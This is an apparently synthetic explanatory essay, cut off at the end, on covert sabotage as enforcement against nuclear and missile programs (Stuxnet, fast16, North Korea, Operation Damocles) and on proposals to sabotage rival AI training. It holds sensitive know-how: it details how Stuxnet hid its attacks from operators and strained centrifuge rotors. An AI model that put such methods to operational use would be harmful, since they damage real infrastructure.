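# Covert sabotage and cyberattack as enforcement against weapons and AI programs

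## Why states turn to secret sabotage

Covert sabotage is secret damage to a program by a sponsor who stays hidden or can deny the act. Much of the public record concerns Iran's nuclear program. An American effort to sabotage it began under President Clinton and grew over the next fifteen years, according to The New York Times' *Diplomacy and Sanctions, Yes. Left Unspoken on Iran?* (2016). The effort included faulty equipment and Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant. Over the same period, assassins widely assumed to work for Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists. Some strategists now propose using similar tools against AI projects they judge too dangerous. The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from 2025, under which rival states would deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

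### The enforcement problem

In each case, a state builds something that other states consider intolerable and refuses their demands to stop. No police force can make it comply, and if the other states bomb the plant, the state that built it can fire back.

*Obama 'sped up' Iran cyberattacks*, a 2012 New York Times report carried by The Irish Times and based on interviews with anonymous officials, describes how George W. Bush's administration turned to sabotage against Iran in 2006. By its account, America's European allies disagreed over what sanctions would cost their own economies. Bush had wrongly accused Saddam Hussein of rebuilding a nuclear program in Iraq, so he had little credibility left to make a public case against Iran. Vice President Dick Cheney urged him to consider a military strike. The administration reviewed its military options several times and concluded that they would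 inflame a region already at war, with uncertain results. Bush then approved the operation that produced Stuxnet, though he was skeptical of it. One participant said the goal was to "throw a little sand in the gears" and buy some time.

Secret sabotage gives states an option between diplomacy or sanctions and open military attack. Diplomacy and sanctions work slowly, need allies, and leave the target's machines running in the meantime. Air strikes stop the machines at once, but a government attacked in public comes under pressure to retaliate. Sabotage can offer some of the same delay without a public attack, and the sponsor doesn't have to defend it to voters or at the United Nations. The target may not know it was attacked. One architect of the early attacks on Natanz said the planners expected the Iranians to blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence. A target that does know can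 still keep quiet, as adversaries did about each other's covert activity in the Korean War.

American officials also wanted the operation against Iran to dissuade Israel from a strike of its own. Sanger, in *Cyber, Drones, and Secrecy* (2017), writes that Washington saw the malware as an alternative to bombing and as a way to focus Israel's energies on a project with a limited risk of war. Several officials said that the only way to persuade the Israelis that the method worked was to involve them in every part of it. The sabotage therefore had to convince Israel while staying hidden from Iran.

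The AI proposals start from the same difficulty. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a possible world in which AI development stays slow because countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that favors an international halt to frontier AI. They see an advantage in this arrangement because it needs only limited cooperation between rivals, but they rate its risk of war as high.

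### Secrecy, blame and threats

Deniability is a sponsor's ability to disown an act even when others strongly suspect the sponsor was responsible. In a June 1948 directive, the National Security Council told the CIA to run operations for which the US government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility" if someone uncovered them. The *Note on U.S. Covert Actions*, from the State Department's Office of the Historian, records that these included sabotage and demolition. Stuxnet is a modern example. In 2017, years after the press had described the operation in detail, Sanger wrote that Washington had never officially acknowledged it.

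In *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, a report for the US Congress, DeVine (2022) uses "covert" for operations that hide the sponsor and "clandestine" for those that hide the operation itself. Sabotage often starts out as both, since the target's engineers may at first blame a fault such as worn bearings. Once they discover the sabotage, only the sponsor remains secret. An American president must generally sign a written finding and notify the congressional intelligence committees before a covert action, so the government has a record even of operations it denies abroad.

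Attribution means working out, and being able to show, who carried out an attack. American intelligence agencies concluded within days that North Korea had hacked Sony Pictures in 2014. They were helped by having broken into North Korean networks four years earlier, which let them look back for traces. The case suggests that a government may know who carried out an attack but struggle to prove it publicly because the proof can expose its own spying.

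Interdiction means stopping, seizing or tampering with goods on their way to a program. In 2006, power supplies for Iran's centrifuges blew up because the United States had diverted and altered them before delivery.

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, up to open war. American officials under President Obama ran classified war games about an Israeli attack on Iran and concluded that the United States could not stay out of the fighting.

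Deterrence is an attempt to discourage an act, and it takes two forms. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, as when a country arms an ally to resist an invader more strongly. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond the act's failure, as when governments promise sanctions against an aggressor even if its attack succeeds. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) uses both examples and applies the distinction to AI, where a threat to ruin a rival's project is denial and a threat to attack the rival's other assets if the project continues is punishment. MIRI considers denial the more stable of the two where it is credible.

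### Enriching uranium

Natural uranium is 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235. Only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction, so most reactors and all uranium bombs need material with a larger share of it. The two isotopes are almost identical chemically but differ slightly in mass, so centrifuges separate them by mass. As the physicist John Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), a rotor spins uranium in gas form at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules drift toward the wall, leaving the gas near the axis very slightly richer in uranium-235.

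A single centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers pass the richer gas forward to further centrifuges and the poorer gas back to earlier ones. Each step has many machines side by side to handle the volume. The Federation of American Scientists' *How a Centrifuge Works* calls this arrangement a cascade.

Enrichment effort is measured in separative work units. The number needed per kilogram of product depends only on the concentrations of the starting material, the product and the waste. Most of the effort comes at low enrichment levels. Holdren's worked example starts from natural uranium and leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in the waste. Making one kilogram of 93 percent uranium, the level that weapon designers are said to prefer, takes 232 kilograms of natural uranium and about 202 units of work. The same kilogram can be made from 19.7 kilograms of 5 percent reactor fuel, and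 producing that fuel takes about 144 of the 202 units. So 71 percent of the work toward a bomb is finished at a level that looks entirely civilian. This is because enrichment consists mostly of removing uranium-238, and most of it is gone by the time the fuel is fit for a power station.

| Uranium-235 content | What it is good for | Share of the work toward 93 percent already done |
| --- | --- | --- |
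| 3.5 percent | Fuel for ordinary power reactors, which use roughly 3 to 5 percent | about 63 percent |
| 20 percent | Some advanced reactors; a bomb is possible in theory but impractically heavy | about 90 percent |
| 60 percent | A working bomb, though a heavier or weaker one | 97 percent |
| 90 percent and above | Weapons grade | over 99 percent |

The figure for 60 percent is Holdren's. The others follow from the standard formula for separative work on his assumptions.

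This arithmetic means that breaking centrifuges delays a program less as its stockpile becomes more enriched. Before the American air strikes of June 2025, Iran had an estimated 20,000 to 22,000 centrifuges and 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Holdren calculates that a quarter of that stock and 1 percent of those machines would be enough to make about 70 kilograms of 93 percent uranium, enough for three bombs, in four and a half months. Building the weapons would take a further month to a year, according to the estimates he considers respectable. An attack that ruined nine machines in ten would severely set back a program that still had to start from natural uranium, but it might barely delay one that already had a stock of 60 percent material.

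A country also cannot unlearn what its engineers know, even if it halts production and shrinks its stockpile, according to *Iran's Centrifuges*, an explainer from the United States Institute of Peace.

### Training an AI model

The AI cases concern data centers, which house specialized chips along with the power supply, cooling and cabling that let the chips work as one computer. Each chip performs enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. According to Barnett and Scher, training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips.

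A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. Chips process large amounts of data and make repeated small corrections to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. The product is the final set of weights, a computer file that anyone with access can copy.

During the training run, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model from which work can restart. If they save one every six hours and something destroys the run on its fortieth day, they lose at most six hours of computation, plus the time it takes to repair or replace the hardware. Subtler interference could set them back further, because they might save several spoiled checkpoints before they noticed. MIRI doubts that this would gain the attacker much, because developers follow a model's performance closely while it trains and can go back to the last good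 version.

An attacker who destroys or buries a kilogram of enriched uranium sets the program back by the work that went into it, but an AI model's weights can be stored in several buildings at once, so destroying one copy may not set the program back. AI also has no equivalent of the 90 percent enrichment mark for weapons-grade uranium. Developers have trouble predicting what their next model will be able to do, and they can improve a model considerably after the main training run, so an outside government would find it hard to tell how close a rival was to a given capability.

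### What to ask of each case

The same four questions apply to every operation, whether against a centrifuge hall or a data center: how much delay it caused, how soon someone discovered it, what the target did next, and whether the risk of war rose or fell.

Delay is the hardest to measure, since it requires comparing the actual program with how it would have run undisturbed. Informed people disagree even about the direction and rough size of the effect. The officials behind the 2012 account said that years of slipping faulty parts and designs into Iran had achieved relatively little. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group that follows nuclear programs, judged in 2010 that disrupting Iran's illegal purchases had slowed its centrifuge work significantly with minimal collateral damage. D'Ascanio (2015) reprints that analysis in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks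 Against Iran*. Both assessments may be right, because the institute counted open measures as well as secret ones, and blocking a shipment may delay a program more than supplying defective parts.

Secret sabotage is often discovered in two stages, which can be years apart. First, the target learns that its failures were deliberate and can start to fix them, after which the sponsor can no longer hit the same place repeatedly. Second, people outside learn who did it, and pressure to retaliate builds.

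The target of sabotage can repair the damage and tighten security, strike back in kind, bargain, or speed up its program. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, argued that sanctions had led Iran to speed up, citing the growth in its centrifuges and fuel stock as the pressure tightened. Sabotage could plausibly have the same effect, but it could also encourage bargaining. The New York Times reported that the covert campaign convinced Iran's elites that outsiders had penetrated their program, and that many of Obama's aides thought this helped bring them to a deal.

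The years of heaviest sabotage against Iran were also years of serious risk of war. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, said that before the nuclear negotiations began the two countries were closer to war than at any time since 1979. Ehud Barak, Israel's former defense minister, recalled that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu nearly ordered an attack three times, coming closest in 2012. Sabotage did not necessarily raise the risk. Iran was enriching more uranium throughout, which itself alarmed Israel, and without the sabotage Israel might have attacked earlier. But given how close war came, sabotage alone is unlikely to have made the situation safe.

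### What the time is for

A program that sabotage sets back by a year will be better guarded when it resumes. The delay is useful only if someone uses it to let sanctions take effect, to negotiate, or to prepare for the program's eventual success. Obama reasoned similarly about Iran, telling aides that if the cyber operation failed, there would be no time for sanctions and diplomacy to work, and Israel might attack.

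In that case governments did use the time. Sanctions cut Iran's oil shipments by more than half, talks followed, and by January 2016 Iran had dismantled much of its nuclear infrastructure and shipped out 98 percent of its nuclear fuel. It is uncertain how much sabotage contributed to this, and The New York Times allowed that Iran might have given way anyway. The result did not last. Within a decade Iran had accumulated its 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, and the United States was bombing its enrichment plants.

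The AI equivalent of that deal would be an agreement that lets each side check what the other is training. Barnett and Scher would want a world of mutual sabotage threats to lead to such an agreement, and they list how to make that transition among their open research questions.

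## Stuxnet and the attempt to repeat it in North Korea

The centrifuges at Natanz broke often even before anyone attacked them. They were IR-1s, based on a European design from around 1970 that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan had stolen, and Iran never got them to run reliably. The most detailed public account of how Stuxnet damaged them is *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) by Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems. He estimates that the IR-1 performed at best half as well as it should have, probably because Iran's engineers kept the gas pressure low to spare the rotors. Iran compensated by using more centrifuges, which it could build faster than they failed.

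Iran built an unusual protection system so that it could keep enriching while centrifuges failed. Sensors picked up vibration in a failing centrifuge, and valves isolated it so that technicians could replace it without stopping the cascade. When too many machines in one stage were out of service, pressure rose in the rest, and an exhaust valve vented the excess gas. Langner judges that Iran could not have sustained enrichment without this system. The first version of Stuxnet attacked the protection system, and a second version, from 2009, attacked the drives that spin the rotors.

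### Reaching an isolated plant

The control computers at Natanz had no internet connection, so someone had to carry the malware inside. The first version spread only when an engineer opened an infected file in software from Siemens, the German company that made the plant's controllers. Langner thinks the attackers put it on a portable computer or a memory stick belonging to someone with access. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that a Dutch mole installed the malware in the fall of 2007.

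Zero Day dates a successful sabotage test in the United States to early 2006, before President Bush authorized the operation. Langner argues that the testing must have used a working copy of an IR-1 cascade running on real uranium gas, because an empty centrifuge responds quite differently to changes in pressure and speed.

The 2009 version could copy itself across local networks and onto memory sticks. It exploited previously unknown flaws in Windows and used stolen digital certificates to look like legitimate software. Langner suggests the attackers may have made this change because they had lost their original route into the plant, or because outside firms they could not reach directly had installed the drive system. Either way, they now relied on contractors, who had to bring their laptops into Natanz to do their work. Those laptops were much less well guarded than the plant. Nicolas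 Falliere, Liam O Murchu and Eric Chien, who analyzed the code for the security company Symantec, traced about 12,000 infections to five organizations with a presence in Iran.

### Pressure first, then speed

Both versions worked through the plant's controllers, the small industrial computers that operate its valves and drives. The first version let them run normally until it detected a rare combination of conditions in the plant. It then recorded 21 seconds of ordinary sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so the operators' screens showed a healthy cascade and the automatic alarms stayed off. Meanwhile, it closed valves at both ends of the cascade and kept the exhaust valves shut. Uranium gas still flowed in but could not get out, so the pressure on the rotors rose.

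The attackers chose not to let the pressure climb too far. At high enough pressure the gas turns solid, which would have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once. Stuxnet monitored the machines closely, apparently so that it could stop before that point. Langner infers that the attackers wanted to strain the rotors so that they would break early, though not necessarily during the attack, because hundreds of simultaneous wrecks would have led Iran's engineers to the cause. The attack would stop working if Iran changed the number of centrifuges in a cascade, as it later did, and a small oversight could have crashed the controllers and exposed the attack. Nobody has established publicly whether the pressure attack broke anything.

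The 2009 version was much simpler. About once a month it changed the rotors' speed, alternating between two methods. One drove them from their normal 63,000 revolutions a minute toward 84,600 for fifteen minutes. The other took fifty minutes to slow them almost to a stop and bring them back up. An IR-1 rotor vibrates at certain speeds as it speeds up or slows down, and it can break each time it passes through one of them.

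Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, calculated that at the top speed in Stuxnet's code, the wall of an IR-1 centrifuge's rotor would move at 443 meters a second. The rotor's aluminum fails at about 440 to 450 meters a second, and they used this match as part of their case that the IR-1 was a target. However, they doubted that the rotors would reach the top speed, because they calculated that fifteen minutes at the code's rate of acceleration would take a rotor to only 94 to 98 percent of it. The rotor might still break if it hit a speed at which it resonates.

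Langner found replayed sensor readings only in the pressure attack, though popular accounts usually attribute them to the speed attack. During the speed attack, Stuxnet suspended the controller's normal program, which stopped updating the speed values in its memory. Any screen showing rotor speed would have stuck at the last normal figure, which would have looked right because the rotors normally run at constant speed. Langner thinks experienced staff could have caught the speed attack much more easily, even by ear if they had taken off their protective headsets.

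### What the inspectors counted

The best evidence of damage comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites. Its quarterly reports listed how many centrifuges Iran had installed at Natanz and how many were enriching uranium. The number installed peaked at 8,692 in November 2009. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 of them.

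Some of those machines would have broken anyway. Officials close to the IAEA told Albright and colleagues that the normal failure rate could reach 10 percent a year. At that rate, a plant with 8,692 centrifuges would lose about 870 a year, or roughly 220 in three months. Losing 1,000 within a few months was several times the normal rate.

The visible trouble was in one of the plant's three sections, module A26, which had 18 cascades of 164 centrifuges each.

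| IAEA report | Cascades enriching | Under vacuum, without uranium gas | Disconnected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| February 2010 | 6 | at most 1 | 11 |

Despite the breakage, Iran's production of enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, then held steady for months. Iran was feeding uranium into six cascades in A26 both before and after the breakage, so the 11 it disconnected probably came from the 12 that were already running without uranium. Losing them would have reduced Iran's spare capacity but not its current output. Albright and colleagues add that operators may have rushed replacement machines to the cascades that were enriching, which would have hidden any breakage there. They also found signs of poor performance. Output stayed far below what the design allowed,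 and over the following months the plant used more uranium gas to make the same amount of product.

None of this proves that Stuxnet broke the machines. Albright and colleagues called it a reasonable explanation and considered others, such as a badly made batch of centrifuges, though a bad batch would not explain why the machines took so long to fail. But the speed attack worked only on particular makes of frequency converter, the device that controls a centrifuge's motor, and neither Albright's team nor the IAEA could confirm that Natanz used those converters. Langner is confident about what the attackers intended, but he concedes that no outsider knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected and that the problems of 2009 could in theory have had another cause.

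### How much time it bought

Albright and colleagues judged that Stuxnet failed if it was meant to destroy every centrifuge quickly. If it was meant to break a limited number and delay Iran's progress without being discovered, they thought it might have succeeded for a while. In August 2010, at least six months after the breakage, six of the 18 cascades in A26 were still out of action.

Obama administration officials estimated that the operation delayed the whole program by 18 months to two years, according to a 2012 New York Times account. Langner also estimates two years. The IAEA counts alone cannot support a figure that high, because they show a temporary loss in one module of a plant whose output was rising.

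Langner argues that a more destructive attack would not have delayed Iran's nuclear program any longer. In the summer of 2010, Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock. He compares this with Pakistan, where an earthquake destroyed 4,000 centrifuges in 1981 without stopping the country from getting the bomb. He thinks the attackers settled for steady, unexplained breakage that would shorten the centrifuges' lives and make Iran's engineers doubt their understanding of their own control system.

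Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, was much more skeptical of Stuxnet's effect in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, a 2013 article in the RUSI Journal. She argued that the evidence of serious damage was circumstantial and that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during the period of the supposed attack. If Iran wanted a bomb, she thought, Stuxnet might even have helped by alerting it to weaknesses it could then fix. The growth in capacity makes a two-year delay harder to believe, though it does not rule out a delay, since capacity might have grown faster without the attack. Her claim that Iran gained overall is more speculative, because Iran's engineers were also learning from ordinary failures and would have improved anyway.

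In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), Jon Lindsay concluded that cyber weapons slightly increase the advantage of strong states over weak ones, because a complex attack on a well-protected target is so hard to plan and carry out. Many commentators had expected them to help weak states and small groups against strong ones. The attack on Natanz supports Lindsay's conclusion. The attackers needed agents, detailed knowledge of the plant and probably a replica of it, and their gains were modest and temporary.

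Langner agrees that Stuxnet itself took the resources of a state, but thinks imitators could do without them if they chose easier targets. Power stations and chemical plants around the world use similar control equipment from a handful of suppliers, and an attacker who does not need to hide or to succeed every time can skip most of the testing. However, his warning concerns ordinary infrastructure and gives little reason to think that a weaker attacker could reach a guarded weapons plant.

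### Discovery, spread and retaliation

Someone uploaded a sample of Stuxnet's first version to a public virus-scanning service in 2007, but for years nobody understood what it was. The second version was much more conspicuous because of its collection of Windows exploits, and VirusBlokAda, a little-known Belarusian antivirus company, found it in 2010. The second version still contained the code for the first version's pressure attack, switched off. Without that leftover code, outsiders might never have identified the first version.

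Stuxnet infected about 100,000 computers worldwide. Officials quoted in the 2012 New York Times account blamed a programming error that let it escape from Natanz on an engineer's laptop. Langner considers this impossible, because an infected controller held only the attack code, not the code that copied Stuxnet to other computers. In his view, the contractors who carried Stuxnet into Natanz also carried it to their other clients, whose networks passed it on. The malware sent the addresses of infected machines back to the attackers, so he thinks they expected and accepted some spread.

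The attackers probably could not have called Stuxnet off, either. The New York Times described Obama asking his advisers whether to shut the operation down and deciding to continue. According to Langner, the attackers could have stopped sending new attack code, but they could not have removed the code already in the controllers. In August 2010 Iran's national telecommunications provider cut the link to the servers the attackers used to monitor and update the malware, and the copies inside Iran then ran on their own.

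Iran admitted little in public. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said enemy software had caused problems in a "limited number" of centrifuges, while Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of the atomic energy agency, said Iran had found the virus before it did any harm. In November 2010 Iran briefly stopped enriching at Natanz without giving a reason. Albright and colleagues could not tell whether it was repairing damage or cleaning its computers. A former member of Iran's computer emergency team told Langner that the team ran no tests of its own in 2010 and learned about the malware from foreign researchers' findings. According to Zero Day, Stuxnet kept doing harm after its discovery because engineers no longer trusted their equipment. The faulty parts Iran had bought abroad, and later the explosions at Natanz, gave them more reason for suspicion.

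Albright and colleagues warned in 2010 that hostile countries might now feel justified in attacking American infrastructure. American officials blamed Iran for two large cyberattacks that followed. In August 2012, malware known as Shamoon erased data on about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. From late 2011 into 2013, attackers flooded the websites of American banks with traffic, which locked customers out of their accounts. The attribution is firmer for the bank attacks, because in 2016 the US Justice Department indicted seven Iranians over them and said they worked for companies acting on behalf of the Revolutionary Guards.

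It is less certain how far either attack was a response to Stuxnet. An NSA document from April 2013, which The Intercept published in 2015, cited intercepted communications as evidence that the bank attacks were retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector. That could mean Stuxnet, but it could also cover other operations. The document identified a data-wiping attack on Iran's own oil industry in April 2012 as a closer model for the Aramco attack. Iran probably did retaliate for the campaign against it, but it chose easier targets in other industries, and no public evidence ties the Aramco attack to Stuxnet in particular.

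### Malware that falsified calculations

In April 2026 researchers revealed another sabotage program, which had stayed secret for far longer. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026), the first public analysis, dates the program's main components to 2005. The program altered the results of high-precision engineering software instead of damaging equipment, and the software appeared to work normally. This makes it the nearest precedent for proposals to degrade a rival's AI training unnoticed.

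Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed two of the malware's targets, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which are commercial programs that engineers use to simulate events such as car crashes and explosions. The malware interfered only with simulations of high explosives, and only once the simulated material reached a density that uranium attains inside an implosion bomb. In such a bomb, explosives compress a uranium core until it can sustain a runaway chain reaction. The malware lowered the simulated pressure figures, which could have made a sound design look like a failure.

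Fast16 spread through the local network, so engineers who checked a calculation by running it on a second computer got the same wrong answer. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, one of the SentinelOne researchers, said in an interview for *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear* (Fountain, 2026) that the idea was to "drive these people nuts". David Albright, head of the Institute for Science and International Security, told Zero Day that the engineers would have wasted time and money fixing a problem that did not exist.

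Symantec is more cautious about fast16's effect. Its researchers note that altering a single output creates inconsistencies elsewhere in a simulation, which an expert might spot. They found code for up to ten builds of the two programs, and the attackers seem to have added support for one older version after a newer one. Perhaps the engineers blamed the software and went back to an earlier release, so the attackers targeted that release too. If so, fast16 was used against engineers who had noticed that something was wrong. But this is a guess based on the order of the code, and nobody has shown that fast16 delayed a weapon.

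The sponsor and the target also remain unconfirmed. The name fast16 appears in a list of drivers among NSA tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in 2017. American hackers used the list to recognize other states' implants and avoid clashes, and the instruction for fast16 was to carry on. This suggests that the sponsor was the United States or an ally. Fountain reports that the CIA and the NSA declined to comment.

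Albright considers Iran the likely target but does not exclude North Korea or Syria. *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*, the institute's analysis in Homeland Security News Wire, describes the victim more generally as a weapons team working on uranium implosion designs. American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, two years before the date on the surviving copy of fast16. Israeli and German agencies believed the work had resumed in 2005. Albright thinks it continued on a much smaller scale, mostly as computer simulation. If so, the simulation software would have been an attractive target, but fast16 may have slowed a project that Iran had already cut back.

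Zero Day treats fast16 and Stuxnet as parallel efforts, and possibly parts of the same campaign, because the attackers behind Stuxnet registered internet domains for it in November 2005, within months of the date of the surviving copy of fast16. SentinelOne describes fast16 as at least five years older than Stuxnet, which is misleading if it suggests that one operation followed the other.

### North Korea

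The United States tried a similar attack on North Korea at about the same time as Stuxnet and failed, according to a May 2015 Reuters report by Joseph Menn that relied on anonymous intelligence sources. One source said that Stuxnet's developers had built a related program that would activate on computers with Korean-language settings. Another, a former senior official, said that American agents could not get it onto the machines that ran the nuclear weapons program.

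The two countries' equipment was probably similar. North Korea, like Iran, had obtained centrifuge technology from Khan, and specialists told Reuters that it probably used Siemens control software too. But Iran had contractors who worked for other clients, a population that used the internet widely, and inspectors whose reports showed the attackers what was happening inside the plant. North Korea had almost no connections to the outside world and had expelled its inspectors in April 2009. In November 2010 it surprised Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, by showing him a modern enrichment hall at Yongbyon that his hosts said held 2,000 centrifuges. Outsiders had little chance of sabotaging a hall they knew so little about. The failure also narrows Lindsay's conclusion, because even the strongest state could not use this method against a much weaker one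 that had sealed itself off.

A later effort concentrated on missiles. In March 2017 David Sanger and William Broad of The New York Times reported that Obama had ordered the Pentagon in early 2014 to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile program, hoping to spoil test launches. American officers call this approach "left of launch" because it acts before the missile takes off, which is to the left of the launch on a timeline. Many missiles then exploded or went off course. The Musudan, an intermediate-range missile, had the worst record, failing in seven of its eight tests in 2016 by the usual count. Supporters believed the attacks had delayed North Korea by several years in building a missile that could reach American cities. Skeptics thought manufacturing errors and incompetence could explain the failures just as well.

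The test record cannot show whether sabotage caused the Musudan's failures, because nobody knows how often the missile would have failed without it. If the tests were independent and half of them would have failed anyway, seven or more failures in eight would happen by chance only about 4 percent of the time, and sabotage would look likely. If the natural failure rate was 70 percent, the same result would occur about a quarter of the time and would be very weak evidence of sabotage. The tests were also not really independent. The Musudan had never flown before 2016, and North Korea launched it again within two weeks of the first failure, which left little time to find and correct a fault. A single uncorrected defect could have caused several failures in a row.

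At Natanz, outsiders could compare quarterly centrifuge counts with a normal breakage rate, and they eventually had the malware. For North Korea's missiles, they had satellite images, radar tracks and the country's own announcements, none of which would reliably show why a part had failed. The people who might know had reasons not to answer candidly. American officials could not discuss a secret program openly, and those who spoke anonymously might have wanted credit for it. North Korea did not want to reveal poor engineering or a security breach.

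In July 2017, less than four years after Obama's order, North Korea successfully tested an intercontinental missile twice, using a different engine from the Musudan's. Sabotage may have delayed the program for part of that time, or North Korea may have spent it learning that the Musudan was badly designed.

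## The killing of weapons scientists

Engineers can replace a broken centrifuge and rerun a spoiled calculation, so some states have targeted the engineers themselves. In 1962 and 1963 Israel attacked and threatened Germans developing rockets for Egypt, in a campaign usually called Operation Damocles.

### German rocket engineers in Egypt

In 1959 a group of specialists from a jet propulsion institute in Stuttgart, two of whom had held key posts at the Nazi rocket center at Peenemünde, offered to recruit and lead a team to build long-range missiles for the Egyptian government. President Gamal Abdel Nasser agreed. Late in 1961 Eugen Sänger, Wolfgang Pilz and Paul Goercke moved to Egypt and hired about 35 experienced Germans. Their colleague Heinz Krug stayed behind to run the group's European front company. This account comes from the Jerusalem Post's *An atmosphere of near panic*, an extract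 from Ronen Bergman's history of Israeli assassinations.

In 1962 Egypt showed its missiles in public, which surprised the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. That August the Mossad photographed an order by Pilz for enough material to make 900 missiles, and Israeli experts began to fear radioactive or chemical warheads. But the intelligence also showed that the missiles' guidance systems barely worked, and that Egypt could not mass-produce the missiles until the German scientists fixed the guidance. Isser Harel, the head of the Mossad, decided to kidnap or kill the Germans.

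American analysts were less worried. A memorandum of March 1963, in the Jewish Virtual Library's *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*, calls the Egyptian effort "far less menacing than the Israelis suggest" and reports no evidence of plans for radioactive warheads. In an intelligence estimate from that December, in the Jewish Virtual Library's *John F. Kennedy Administration* (1963), analysts expected a few missiles with a payload of 500 pounds at most, half of which would miss their targets by more than five to ten miles. They called the missiles' military value "trifling". In another American estimate, held by the National Security Archive, analysts assumed that Egypt would need continued help from the West German technicians to deploy even these. Harel overrated the threat, but he seems to have been right that the program depended on the technicians.

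Krug was the first target. In September 1962 a Mossad agent posing as an Egyptian lured him to a house outside Munich. Bergman writes that the Mossad flew him to Israel and interrogated him for months, that he told them so much that an internal report referred to an "intelligence encyclopedia", and that Harel then had him shot. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Damocles* says instead that Otto Skorzeny, a former SS officer working for the Mossad, killed Krug and that a team of Israelis buried him in a forest near Munich. Bergman quotes Mossad reports, so his version is probably more reliable. If it is right, the Mossad gained far more from capturing Krug than from killing him.

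In November two parcel bombs reached Pilz's office, maiming his secretary and killing five Egyptian workers. Pilz was unhurt. In February 1963 Hans Kleinwächter, an electronics expert, escaped an ambush. The campaign became public when Swiss police arrested two Mossad agents, the Israeli Joseph Ben-Gal and the Austrian Otto Joklik, for trying to frighten Goercke through his daughter. The Swiss convicted and expelled them, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency report *Five German rocket experts leave Egypt 500 still at work there*.

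Harel lost his job over the scandal, having clashed with Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion. Ben-Gurion wanted good relations with West Germany because its reparations sustained Israel's economy and German contacts were quietly helping to pay for the nuclear reactor at Dimona, while Harel was leaking bitterly anti-German stories to the press (Oren 2022, *Stopping the Development of Weapons of Mass Destruction*). Israel won little sympathy abroad. The West German government stayed passive, and so did Austria, whose citizens were helping Egypt build military aircraft (Riegler 2016, *Agenten Wissenschaftler und Todesstrahle*). Riemer and Podeh (2026), in *The effectiveness of coercive intelligence disclosure*, use Israel's public campaign over the Germans to show that governments that publish intelligence to pressure others can fall short of their aims or damage themselves.

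### What ended the Egyptian program

Press reports from 1964 and 1965 indicate that Germans were still working in Egypt after 1963, contradicting some popular accounts that the violence and diplomatic pressure had driven them out by the end of that year. After the Swiss trial, the leading Germans in Cairo told JTA that about 500 of their countrymen were still working on Egypt's rockets and jet aircraft. Most worked on aircraft, and the rocket team was much smaller.

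West Germany began to draw German scientists home from Egypt with better jobs in 1964. JTA's *Germany reportedly luring scientists from Egypt with higher pay* cited unconfirmed reports from Cairo that two of about ten German rocket scientists had left and that some 120 workers at an aircraft factory had given notice. Egypt could replace them at first. More than 120 new German technicians and engineers arrived that winter, more than had left, according to JTA's *Number of German rocket experts reported increasing in Egypt*.

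The decline came in 1965. JTA's *German scientists reported leaving Cairo worked on rockets* counted at least 80 departures in five months and gave three reasons, none of them fear of the Mossad: Egypt was quarreling with Bonn over West Germany's decision to open diplomatic relations with Israel, it was short of the hard currency it used to pay the Germans, and the West German government and industry were offering them money to return. Pilz resigned that June. By January 1966 about 40 foreign experts remained in the rocket program, down from 65 a year earlier, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Rocket Speed-Up In Egypt*, which also says the program had had trouble with the guidance system from the start.

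The attacks may even have kept Pilz in Egypt longer. In JTA's *German rocket expert says Nasser will be able to orbit satellites*, he says he had no plans to go home because the West German authorities had not sufficiently guaranteed his safety.

The intelligence analyst Owen Sirrs argues that Israeli coercion and Bonn's efforts to bring the Germans home together crippled the program, according to a review of his book *Nasser and the Missile Age in the Middle East* (2007). In his account, Nasser scrapped it after the missiles performed dismally in the 1967 war. FAS's *Missile Programs* puts the cancellation in 1966, when West Germany ended the cooperation. In a 1982 study that Oren describes, the Mossad's own historians doubted whether the campaign had been worth it and thought Israel might have exaggerated the affair's importance. The campaign had been hugely expensive, and Harel had given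 spying on Arab states a lower priority while it lasted.

The job offers and Egypt's shortage of money are the most likely reasons the Germans left the program, because they left soon after both but stayed for about two years after the bombs. The violence may still have contributed indirectly, since the scandal gave the West German government a reason to want its citizens out of Egypt. But the offers could only work because the Germans were hired foreigners with better options elsewhere.

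### Iran

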